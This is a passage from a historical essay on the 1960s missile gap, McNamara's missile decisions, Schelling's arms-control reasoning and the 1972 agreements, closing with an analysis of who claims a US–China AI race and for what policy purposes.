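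Carl Kaysen, who worked on national security in the White House, told WGBH in 1986 that he and the science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had thought 500 or 600 Minutemen would be enough, with half to two-thirds of the submarines McNamara originally proposed. He remembered that proposal as 36 submarines, which would make his own figure 18 to 24. These numbers are close to Eisenhower's last plan of 540 Minutemen and 19 submarines. By Kaysen's standard, about 40 to 50 per cent of the Minuteman and Polaris missiles in service in 1967 were unnecessary.

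After September 1961, the government approved 400 Minutemen and 12 submarines. At the prices in McNamara's draft, they would have cost about $5 billion to buy and run for five years. His whole programme for strategic forces from 1963 to 1967 came to $31.3 billion.

Kaysen argued about the number of missiles with Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's analysts. The first missiles would hit the largest cities and later ones would hit smaller cities, so each additional missile would do less damage. Enthoven wanted to keep adding missiles until he reached the "flat of the curve", where more missiles would add little damage. Kaysen answered that the curve never becomes completely flat, so somebody still has to decide where to stop.

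Kermit Gordon, the Budget Director, used McNamara's own figures to make a similar point to President Johnson two years later. By then McNamara had adopted the standard of "assured destruction", which required the United States to be able to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after a Soviet attack. Gordon's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963) projects what different numbers of Minutemen would add to the rest of the American force in 1969.

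| Minutemen | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |

The United States could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles in the expected case. In the pessimistic case it needed about 950, the number the government had already approved. This is a serious argument for 950 if a president wants to be safe even when nearly everything goes wrong. But McNamara adopted the standard after he had chosen the force, so the standard cannot explain his choice in 1961.

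### Why the correction did not reverse the buildup

McNamara slowed the buildup. For the 1963 budget he asked for 100 more Minutemen in silos, while the Air Force wanted 600. Spending on strategic offensive forces was due to fall from $9.1 billion in the 1962 budget to $5.3 billion in 1965, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, written in the White House in 1963. LeMay was already complaining about McNamara's cuts three days before the agencies approved the September estimate. McNamara had rejected the Air Force's request before the correction strengthened the case against it.

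Kaysen thought McNamara had kept to 1,000 missiles partly because of Kennedy's campaign, what Democrats in Congress had said during it, and Air Force demands. He was recalling an argument he had lost 25 years earlier, but documents from the time support him on Congress and the public. In November 1961 the advisers warned Kennedy that many Americans believed national security required ever more missiles. One argument Gordon listed against his own proposal in 1963 was that it would be hard to get Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further strategic buildup. Desmond Ball examines the politics at book length in *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press).

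The armed services also bargained over the number of missiles. Before McNamara took office, he asked each of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what forces they would want without Eisenhower's spending limits. Each asked for exactly what Eisenhower had cut, according to an official history of the Joint Chiefs. The chiefs could not agree on the size of the strategic force. For the 1963 budget, the Army, Navy and Marine chiefs would accept at most 100 more Minuteman missiles in silos.

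Kaysen said the Air Force reached its high numbers by adding a safety margin at every step of the calculation, so that the margins multiplied. Three assumptions that each raise the requirement by half will together more than triple it. McNamara's figure of 1,000 missiles fell between the Air Force's 2,600 and Kaysen's 500 or 600, as a compromise would, although McNamara presented it as the result of analysis.

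There is less evidence that contracts kept missile numbers high. McNamara, Gordon and Kennedy's advisers do not mention jobs or contractors in their memoranda, but officials may avoid putting such reasons in writing. McNamara was expanding production capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month, or over 700 a year, but then planned to increase the force by only about 100 a year. He would have ordered more if he had mainly wanted to keep the factories busy.

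The administration also feared a new gap. Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library that Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had fewer than expected. The answer was that the Soviets might start a large programme at any time and be ahead in four years, which nobody could rule out in 1961. But McNamara weakened this argument in his own draft. He told Kennedy that the United States would notice a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond, and that new factory capacity would let it have additional Minutemen ready in about 26 months. If he was right on both points, he could have waited for evidence before ordering more.

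By 1963 some officials had a further reason to continue the buildup. Major W. Y. Smith of the White House staff argued that the Soviets were more likely to accept arms control if they needed it to relieve the pressure on their economy. If the Americans cut back on their own, the Soviets would get that relief without promising anything. This argument could justify the buildup however many missiles the Soviets had.

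The false estimates therefore mattered most before September 1961. They helped to create a programme of 600 Minutemen and 29 submarines, and to make the public expect more. After that, officials who wanted a smaller force had to argue for cutting an existing plan.

### Whether survivable missiles were worth having anyway

Defenders of the buildup can say that it made deterrence safer however many missiles the Soviets had. Missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy than bombers on open airfields, so a president would be under less pressure to launch them early in a crisis. McNamara argued in his draft that the United States could have three times as many ICBMs as the Soviets and still be inadequately protected if the missiles were exposed and close together. The Soviets eventually built a large ICBM force, and by then American missiles that could survive an attack were useful.

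This is a good argument for building Polaris and putting Minutemen in silos, but a much weaker one for building 1,000 Minutemen, because the number needed depends partly on how many missiles the enemy has. Each Soviet ICBM carried one warhead, so if the Soviets had fired 25 and all had worked perfectly, they could have destroyed at most 25 of 600 well-separated silos. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that even today the United States could deter attacks with submarines alone.

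Kennedy wanted the missiles for more than retaliation. On a tape from 5 December 1962, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, he said the first purpose of the buildup was to deter the Russians. The second was to attack them if they seemed about to attack, or to reduce the damage they could do. For the second purpose, the number of Soviet missiles and bombers mattered a great deal, because the American missiles would be aimed at them.

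The small size of the Soviet force made an American first strike easier to imagine. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kaysen and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, drafted a rough plan for a limited attack on Soviet missile and bomber bases. Kaysen told WGBH that they had little confidence in the plan and did not recommend it, but he thought it was worth studying, partly because the Americans had identified so few operational Soviet ICBM sites.

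### Soviet reactions

The best-documented Soviet reaction was to a speech that the American official Roswell Gilpatric gave in October 1961. Naftali thinks it pushed Khrushchev into a more dangerous policy. Naftali cites records of the Soviet leadership in which Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and that the Americans were adopting his own method of negotiating from a "position of strength". According to Naftali, Khrushchev could no longer frighten the Americans with imaginary missiles, so he decided to frighten them by putting pressure on them around the world.

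Naftali believes that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but he presents that as his own judgment. The theory makes military sense because, from Cuba, Khrushchev could threaten American cities with the shorter-range missiles he already had, without waiting for more ICBMs. But he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, a motive the missile balance does not explain. Even if Naftali is right, Khrushchev was reacting to the existing American lead and to Gilpatric's announcement of it, so a smaller Minuteman order in late 1961 might not have changed his decision.

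It is harder to show that the American buildup caused the later Soviet one. The order of events fits, since the Soviets greatly expanded their ICBM force in the 1960s and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. In November 1961, Kennedy's advisers asked whether the proposed American force would lead the Soviets to build missiles they otherwise might not, but admitted that they could not answer with any confidence. Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library that the 1,000 American ICBMs may have spurred the Soviets to match them, but that others think the Soviets would have built as many anyway.

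Khrushchev had committed himself to strategic missiles before Kennedy took office, so the Soviets would probably have built a substantial force whatever McNamara ordered. But they might have built a smaller one, or built it more slowly, if the United States had stopped at 600 Minutemen. McNamara said in 1967 that the American buildup had influenced Soviet plans. To establish how much, historians would need records showing how Soviet leaders considered the American numbers when setting their own production targets.

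## How the same fear was used to argue for arms control

Some of the people who most feared a surprise attack on SAC's bases concluded that the United States should work with the Soviet Union to make such an attack less tempting. They included an economist, several scientists and one of the Gaither panel's two directors. They agreed with the Air Force that American bombers were exposed, but they thought the Soviets might be afraid too, and that frightened Soviet leaders were a danger to the United States.

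Naftali, a historian of the Khrushchev years, said at the JFK Library that Russian records show Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. Nobody in Washington could read those records in 1958, so advocates of arms control had to make their case without them.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, set out the problem in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which he included in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980). The paper begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

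Schelling wanted to know whether two calm, calculating governments could fall into this trap. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being caught by surprise −0.5, so both preferred peace to even a successful attack. He then added a chance that each side would attack anyway, through madness, misjudgment or accident. Attacking becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds 50 per cent for both. At 20 per cent, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

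In this model fear does not feed on itself. Either the original danger is large enough to make somebody strike first, or it isn't, and both sides can see that. The spiral appears only when Schelling adds warning systems that make mistakes. A radar operator can take a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment, any rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Fear can then grow in steps:

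1. American commanders come to think a Soviet attack is more likely, so they decide to launch on weaker evidence.
2. This makes an American launch by mistake more likely.
3. Soviet commanders notice the greater danger and lower their own standard of evidence.
4. The Americans now have more to fear than they did at the start, and lower their standard again.

The process may settle down instead of escalating without limit, but it leaves both sides with a higher risk of war than necessary. In the simplest version of the model, where the two sides are identical, both would be better off without warning systems. But neither can safely relax alone, and an agreement to relax together would be hard to enforce because neither can see how long the other will wait to be sure that a warning is real.

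Schelling therefore looked for changes that each side could observe. The most useful was to protect the weapons. In his model, a government prefers to strike first once the chance of being attacked exceeds 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack. If protection cuts that value from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 50 to 90 per cent. In practice, a commander whose missiles can survive an attack has time to find out whether an alarm is real.

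It follows that the United States should want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack as well. Schelling thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect missile submarines, if only because the Soviets might find one first, but he thought Americans should hope the search failed. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the poorer side's warning system. Unlike traditional disarmament, this approach protected weapons and left cities exposed, which Schelling compared to an exchange of hostages.

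His reasoning did not always favour fewer weapons. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below 100, more than 800 for a force of 400, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. So a high limit on both sides can be safer than a low one, and a small amount of cheating matters less under a high limit.

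An American official could have used this arithmetic to defend 1,000 Minutemen. But Schelling was describing roughly equal forces, and in 1961 the Soviets had only a handful of ICBMs. A large American force would survive a Soviet attack, but it would also give the Soviets more reason to fear an American attack. Schelling thought the example too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race.

Schelling cited Albert Wohlstetter on the danger to SAC, so he relied partly on the same alarming picture as everyone else, but his proposals depended on it much less. Protected forces and good communications would reduce the danger if the Soviets were building hundreds of missiles. Even if they were not, these measures would help prevent a war by mistake and would give the Soviets no new reason to build.

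### The surprise-attack conference of 1958

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "open skies", a plan to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Three years later the two governments agreed to send experts to Geneva to discuss surprise attack. The Office of the Historian's document list *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that the Secretary of State asked the President's science adviser, James Killian, to explore the subject, and Killian replied that the problem was not just technical.

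The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared the American position in August. Its members signed as individuals, and they were an unlikely group to agree. The chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired the group. The signers included Curtis LeMay, who later fought McNamara for more missiles, and Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 and Corona programmes for the CIA.

They concluded that observers alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive surprise attack, because missiles would leave too little time for a warning and the signs of an attack would become more ambiguous. They thought it would be better to make an attack unrewarding by limiting the forces on both sides and protecting the ones meant for retaliation. Inspection would be more useful for preventing an accidental war, for example after an unexplained nuclear explosion. LeMay had put his name to much the same analysis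 as Schelling's, but it did not persuade him to want fewer American missiles.

The group also thought the United States would probably gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced inspection scheme. American officials knew much less about Soviet forces than the Soviets could learn about American ones. Inspectors with free access to Soviet territory could have settled the argument about the missile gap. But the group did not expect any scheme to begin before late 1960, and by then Corona had returned its first photographs. Khrushchev also had good reason to refuse inspections, which would have exposed his bluff.

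The conference opened on 10 November 1958, with five Western and five Eastern delegations. The Office of the Historian names William C. Foster as the American representative. Foster had directed the Gaither panel with Robert Sprague. Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also attended. Wohlstetter advised the delegation, according to an editor's introduction to him in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

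The Western experts wanted to discuss how to observe missiles, aircraft and troops, while the Soviets wanted to discuss limits on weapons and bases, including a ban on nuclear weapons in part of central Europe. The working group had warned that the talks would probably achieve little unless the Americans were willing to go beyond inspection. The Americans were unwilling, and the delegations went home on 18 December without an agreement.

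The attention to surprise attack affected American thinking more than Soviet policy. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling wrote that ideas about arms control had changed widely over the previous year or so, largely because of that attention. Military officers had tended to see disarmament as a threat to their forces. Schelling could now tell them that cooperation with an enemy might improve those forces, and he hoped the armed services would eventually support it.

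### From theory to agreements

Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that would make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. By this definition, an agreement could be worth having even if it removed no weapons.

Kennedy offered the United Nations something much grander on 25 September 1961. In his *Address to the UN General Assembly* he challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race" that would end in general and complete disarmament. He made six proposals:

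- a ban on nuclear tests
- an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons
- a ban on giving other countries control of nuclear weapons
- a ban on nuclear weapons in space
- the gradual destruction of existing nuclear weapons
- a halt to the unlimited production of missiles and bombers, followed by their gradual destruction

Kennedy argued that in an arms race a country's security may shrink as its arsenal grows. That week the White House had McNamara's draft plan for a much larger missile force. Kennedy said openly that the crisis over Berlin compelled him to rearm, and that he looked beyond it to disarmament. But he had just learned that the United States was well ahead, and he did not offer to hold back any of the missiles in McNamara's plan.

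On September 26, 1961, President Kennedy signed the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and he appointed William Foster to run it. Foster's new job was to find ways to limit ICBMs, four years after he had helped lead a panel that wanted 600 of them.

The first practical agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's messages. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Schelling had suggested that such a link might help if, for example, a bomb exploded by accident on a Soviet base, because the Soviets could quickly tell the Americans that they knew it was an accident. But he thought that words would usually not be enough. In most crises each side would also have to prove where its forces were and what they were doing,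 so he wanted inspectors and equipment ready in advance, which the hotline did not provide.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. According to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*, McNamara told senators that the United States could still develop a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons for the B-52 without any tests, and a 35-megaton warhead for the Titan missile with underground tests.

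The treaty reduced radioactive fallout and gave the two governments practice in reaching agreements, but it did little about surprise attack. The weapons became safer from attack mainly because each country put its missiles in silos and submarines. Schelling had written that the two sides might achieve stability without cooperating, or might cooperate and still fail to achieve it.

### Wiesner and York

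Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York are often cited as men who went from the Gaither study to arms control. Wiesner had the larger role, as a member of the study's steering group. York, who ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, was one of the many specialists who helped, but he did not sign the report.

Neither Wiesner nor York simply changed sides. Wiesner attended the Geneva conference a year after the Gaither report, and in 1961, as Kennedy's science adviser, he still thought the country needed 500 or 600 Minutemen. York ran research and engineering at the Pentagon from 1958 to 1961, during the missile gap. He later advised the arms control agency and, from 1979 to 1981, led the American side in talks on a complete test ban.

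In October 1964, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York published an article in *Scientific American* in favour of extending the test ban to underground tests. They wrote that both great powers were steadily losing security as their military power grew, and that the problem had "no technical solution". A government could always build a better weapon, but its rival could counter it. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), York went further and blamed the United States for most of the steps that had set the pace of the arms race.

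They were hard to dismiss because they knew the weapons, and York had helped to build them. But that experience did not make them experts on what Soviet leaders would do if the Americans stopped, and their argument depended on Soviet behavior as much as the Air Force's did.

### McNamara's explanation of the arms race

On 18 September 1967, McNamara told an audience of newspaper editors in San Francisco how the American missile force had become so large. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not be sure that it didn't, so he ordered enough missiles to be safe if it did. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large force. The Soviets then had to plan against the force the Americans had built, and McNamara thought this must have affected their own programme. The U.S.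 Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) uses his phrase for the process, the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon".

Under this explanation, an arms race can happen even if neither side wants one. Each government assumes the worst about the other and builds enough weapons to be safe, which makes the other's worst-case assumption more realistic.

McNamara's account also flattered his own decisions. In 1961 he had assured Kennedy that the United States would notice a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. His account also left out the pressure from Congress and the Air Force. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought that pressure was the main reason for his decisions, and called the missile gap a "costly fraud" in which McNamara had acquiesced against his better judgment.

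In the abridged text of his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara still says that security depends on assuming the worst plausible case. By his figures, this planning had produced a large margin. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If both governments kept planning for the worst case, they needed an agreement to limit the forces each might have to face.

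McNamara's immediate aim was to resist a large missile defence. The Soviets were building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow, and many in Congress wanted the United States to do the same. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967), in the *Washington Star*, reported McNamara's argument that a "heavy" system would cost about $40 billion and that the Soviets could defeat it by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than it had interceptors. He argued that they would build those extra warheads, and that both countries would spend a great deal of money without becoming safer.

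He had already tried this argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Gwertzman, Kosygin replied only that his country saw nothing provocative in defending itself.

After explaining why missile defences were futile, McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" system directed at China, at a cost of $5 billion. Senator William Fulbright predicted that it would "be thick before long". Officials expected China to have 10 to 50 crude ICBMs by the mid-1970s, which might kill 5 to 10 million Americans without a defence and fewer than a million with one. That forecast was wrong, as China did not deploy a missile that could reach the mainland United States until about 1981.

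The history of the 1960s only partly supports the action-reaction theory. The Moscow defences were one of the Americans' main reasons for putting several warheads on each missile. It is much less clear that the Minuteman buildup caused the Soviet one that followed.

By then, American estimates were also no longer too high. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the Soviets to have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, compared with the agencies' 1965 estimate of 514 to 582. In a later draft, he wrote that the Soviets were again building faster than the agencies had forecast, though not faster than the high estimate he used for planning. In 1974 Wohlstetter collected such cases and argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet missiles for years, so exaggerated fear could not have been driving the race. This was a fair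 objection to treating the missile gap as proof that officials always overestimate a rival, but it did not show that the overestimates of 1957 to 1961 had been harmless.

### Satellites and the agreements of 1972

In March 1967 President Johnson told a private gathering in Nashville that space photography alone was worth ten times what the space programme had cost. He said he knew from the photographs how many missiles the enemy had, and that the United States had been building things it did not need to build.

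Satellites also removed an obstacle that had blocked arms control since the 1950s. The Americans would not accept limits without inspection, and the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. With satellites, each side could count the other's missile sites without sending inspectors.

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at about 1,050 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Each side would check the other by "national technical means". The agreements did not mention satellites, but the phrase covered them, including the American Corona satellites, the last of which was launched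 the day before the signing. Both countries promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The ban on deliberate concealment came close to something Schelling had asked for. He distinguished inspections that catch the guilty from inspections that let the innocent prove their innocence, and thought a government that was keeping its word would want the second kind. Khrushchev had gained in 1960 from hiding how few missiles he had, but by 1972 the Soviets had a large force and could gain from letting the Americans count it.

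The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to build and stays in one place. But the satellite photographs that had corrected one false estimate could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the interim agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed under the limit.

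### Forecasts of disaster in the cause of restraint

Advocates of arms control also made alarming forecasts. On 27 December 1960, the British novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless the nuclear powers agreed to restrict their weapons, the arms race would speed up, and China and several other countries would have bombs within six years. Within ten years at most, he said, some of the bombs would go off. He called this a certainty, but he was including accidents and acts of madness, so his claim differs slightly from the prediction of near-certain nuclear war that people often remember. He said that any agreement had risks, but that a sane man would choose a risk over certain disaster.

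Snow's argument resembles Joseph Alsop's argument for more missiles. Both men said the possible harm was so great that the country could not wait for better evidence. Snow made the stronger claim, because Alsop said only that nobody could rule out the worst case.

By the end of 1970 most of Snow's conditions had come true. The great powers had kept testing underground and had built thousands more weapons, and France and China had joined them. Yet no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs had gone off and scattered plutonium, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

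Snow's defenders could reply that the world was lucky, or that the test ban and the hotline changed the outcome. There is some support for the first reply. The New York Review of Books quotes McNamara's later judgment that the world came "within a hairbreadth of nuclear war" over Cuba, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev were lucky as well as wise. The hotline and the test ban can't explain why the world survived that crisis, because both came after it.

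Ten years without an explosion refute a claim of certainty but not a claim of serious danger. The world had a 10 per cent chance of getting through the decade if the true risk was 90 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if it was 10 per cent. The peaceful outcome is nine times as likely under the lower figure, which counts heavily against Snow. But a peaceful decade hardly distinguishes a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and either would have been a very good reason for arms control. An essay from The Breakthrough Institute on the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic warning of catastrophe, raises a related criticism, that treating a risk as infinite makes it harder to compare it with other risks or to decide which ones are worth taking.

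Kennedy's best-known forecast was more careful. On 21 March 1963 he told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, unless the test-ban talks succeeded, there "may" be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. But he had an interest in being believed, because he wanted a treaty that the Senate would have to approve.

By 1975, six countries had tested nuclear weapons or devices, and Israel almost certainly had weapons too, which would make seven. The condition Kennedy attached to his forecast had changed because of the partial test ban of 1963 and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The forecast may therefore have been wrong, or it may have helped to prevent the spread it described.

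If restraint explains the whole difference between Kennedy's forecast of nuclear powers by 1975 and the actual number, at least eight more countries would otherwise have had the bomb by then. For each one, historians would need evidence of a real weapons programme, a decision to stop it, and records linking that decision to a treaty, a threat or a promise of protection. Sweden gave up such a programme in the 1960s, though cost and doubts about the bomb's military use also counted. Taiwan and South Korea stopped work under American pressure, but mostly after 1975. Many other countries could have built a bomb but never seriously tried. Kennedy's forecast was therefore probably too high for much the same reason as the missile estimates, because officials confused what countries could build with what they would build. Restraint probably prevented some of the spread he feared, but not most of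 it.

The same test applies to those who promoted the missile gap. American intelligence later dated the Soviet decision not to deploy many SS-6s to 1958, before the United States had a single ICBM unit in service and three years before Kennedy enlarged the American programme. The forecast for 1961 was therefore wrong, and its promoters could not defend it by saying that the Soviets built few missiles because the United States had responded so strongly.

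## Who claims an AI gap, and for what purpose

Most Americans who warn about Chinese AI now say that America has a short lead. Some predict that China will have the best models, but they seldom claim that it already does. Unlike the missile forecasts of 1960, the claim of a short lead has support from people who gain little by it. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, puts the top Chinese models behind the American ones "by several months or more". The policy implications of a short lead are less clear. People have used it to argue for both fewer and more chip sales to China, and for both freeing AI companies from regulation and slowing them down.

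### The "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and it did about as well on several tests as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, took up the comparison in the Senate a few days later and warned that if America fell behind China in AI, it would fall behind everywhere. He and three other senators had already proposed in 2024 that the government spend $32 billion a year on AI.

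The comparison between R1 and Sputnik is loose. The Soviets put a satellite into orbit before the Americans did, but OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1 appeared. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could follow quickly and cheaply, which supports the claim that the American lead was short but not the claim that China was ahead. Like Sputnik, though, which didn't show how many missiles the Soviets would build, R1 didn't show how much compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models) Chinese companies would have in later years.

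Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, thought people had overreacted. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that many had not followed the field and did not realise costs had been falling for some time. He still wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* quotes him explaining that AI systems can help make better AI systems, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

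Two weeks before R1 came out, Amodei (2025) and a co-author had asked for the same limits in a newspaper article of 6 January, which called for "strong export controls" because China was trying to catch up. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also used R1 to support an existing policy. He said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had promised to do so during his campaign and did it on the day R1 was released. People who wanted a policy before R1 may still be right about it, but R1 can't have been their original reason, and it could hardly be a good argument for every policy that people attached to it.

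### Ahead, about to pass, or close behind

Claims that China is ahead are usually about something other than the best models. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports this claim, but it also describes American companies putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres while Chinese developers invest a fraction as much. Wang's comparison therefore depends heavily on whether he was counting government spending or all spending.

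Jensen Huang made the best-known forecast that China would pass the United States. He runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was "going to win the AI race", and mentioned its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should win by attracting developers worldwide. Both the forecast and the later claim of a narrow American lead suited a company that wanted to sell chips to more countries.

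Sometimes a news report's forecast appears only in its headline. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spoke about AI at an event held by the news site Breitbart. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered his remarks under the headline *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), or "China may overtake the US in the technological race for AI, the Pentagon has said". The report quotes him as saying only that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the United States did not lead. That is a claim about the consequences of losing, and someone who thinks America is far ahead could believe it too.

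The table lists the main claims. "Passing" refers to claims that China will or may overtake the United States, and "short lead" refers to claims that China is close behind.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Evidence offered | Interest | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI, January 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" and risks falling behind | Passing | Growing Chinese abilities | Sells to the Pentagon | A five-point government plan |
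| Chuck Schumer, Senate Democrat, January 2025 | R1 as a "Sputnik moment" | Passing | R1 | Had his own AI spending plan | Federal investment in AI |
| David Sacks, White House, January 2025 | The race is "very competitive" | Short lead | R1 | Served Trump; technology investor | Fewer rules for AI companies |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" | Short lead | R1 | Needs data, power and customers | Access to copyrighted data, faster building, more government use of AI |
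| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, November 2025 | China is "going to win", then "nanoseconds behind" | Passing, then short lead | Chinese energy costs and regulation | Sells chips, and wants to sell them in China | Fewer export limits and fewer state rules |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | America leads clearly in compute, but Chinese models are not far behind | Short lead | Chip output, smuggling, copying of American models | Competes with Chinese developers | Tighter export controls |
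| Emil Michael, Pentagon, August 2026 | American superiority is at risk if America does not lead | Neither; a condition | None in his quoted words | Runs Pentagon research | American leadership in AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September 2026 | A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" | Short lead | Possible military uses, such as drones | Runs a leading company | A slowdown no longer than the American lead |

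Elected officials have also moved towards claiming that America's lead in AI is shrinking. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried that China was eroding that lead.

A claim that the lead is short is easier to test than the missile forecasts were, because it concerns models that exist now. But whether a lead is short depends on how long it needs to be. A six-month lead might matter a great deal if the first country to reach some level of AI could then stop everyone else from reaching it. It would matter much less if AI spreads through an economy over decades, as electricity did. Most of the speakers in the table gave some evidence about the size of the lead but little about how long it needs to be.

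### How companies took the argument to Washington

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon made use of these fears. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

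One early claim about China's AI resembles the rumour that Thomas Lanphier took to Allen Dulles. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Altman said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

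The AI race then became a standard argument against regulation. In 2024 Californian legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that told Californians the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, advertised on Facebook and television about the race with China, and its head argued that varying state laws would help China surge ahead. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm backed a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

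Original documents support much of this account. OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and connects the company's requests to the rivalry with China. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not train on copyrighted works, the race would effectively be over. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

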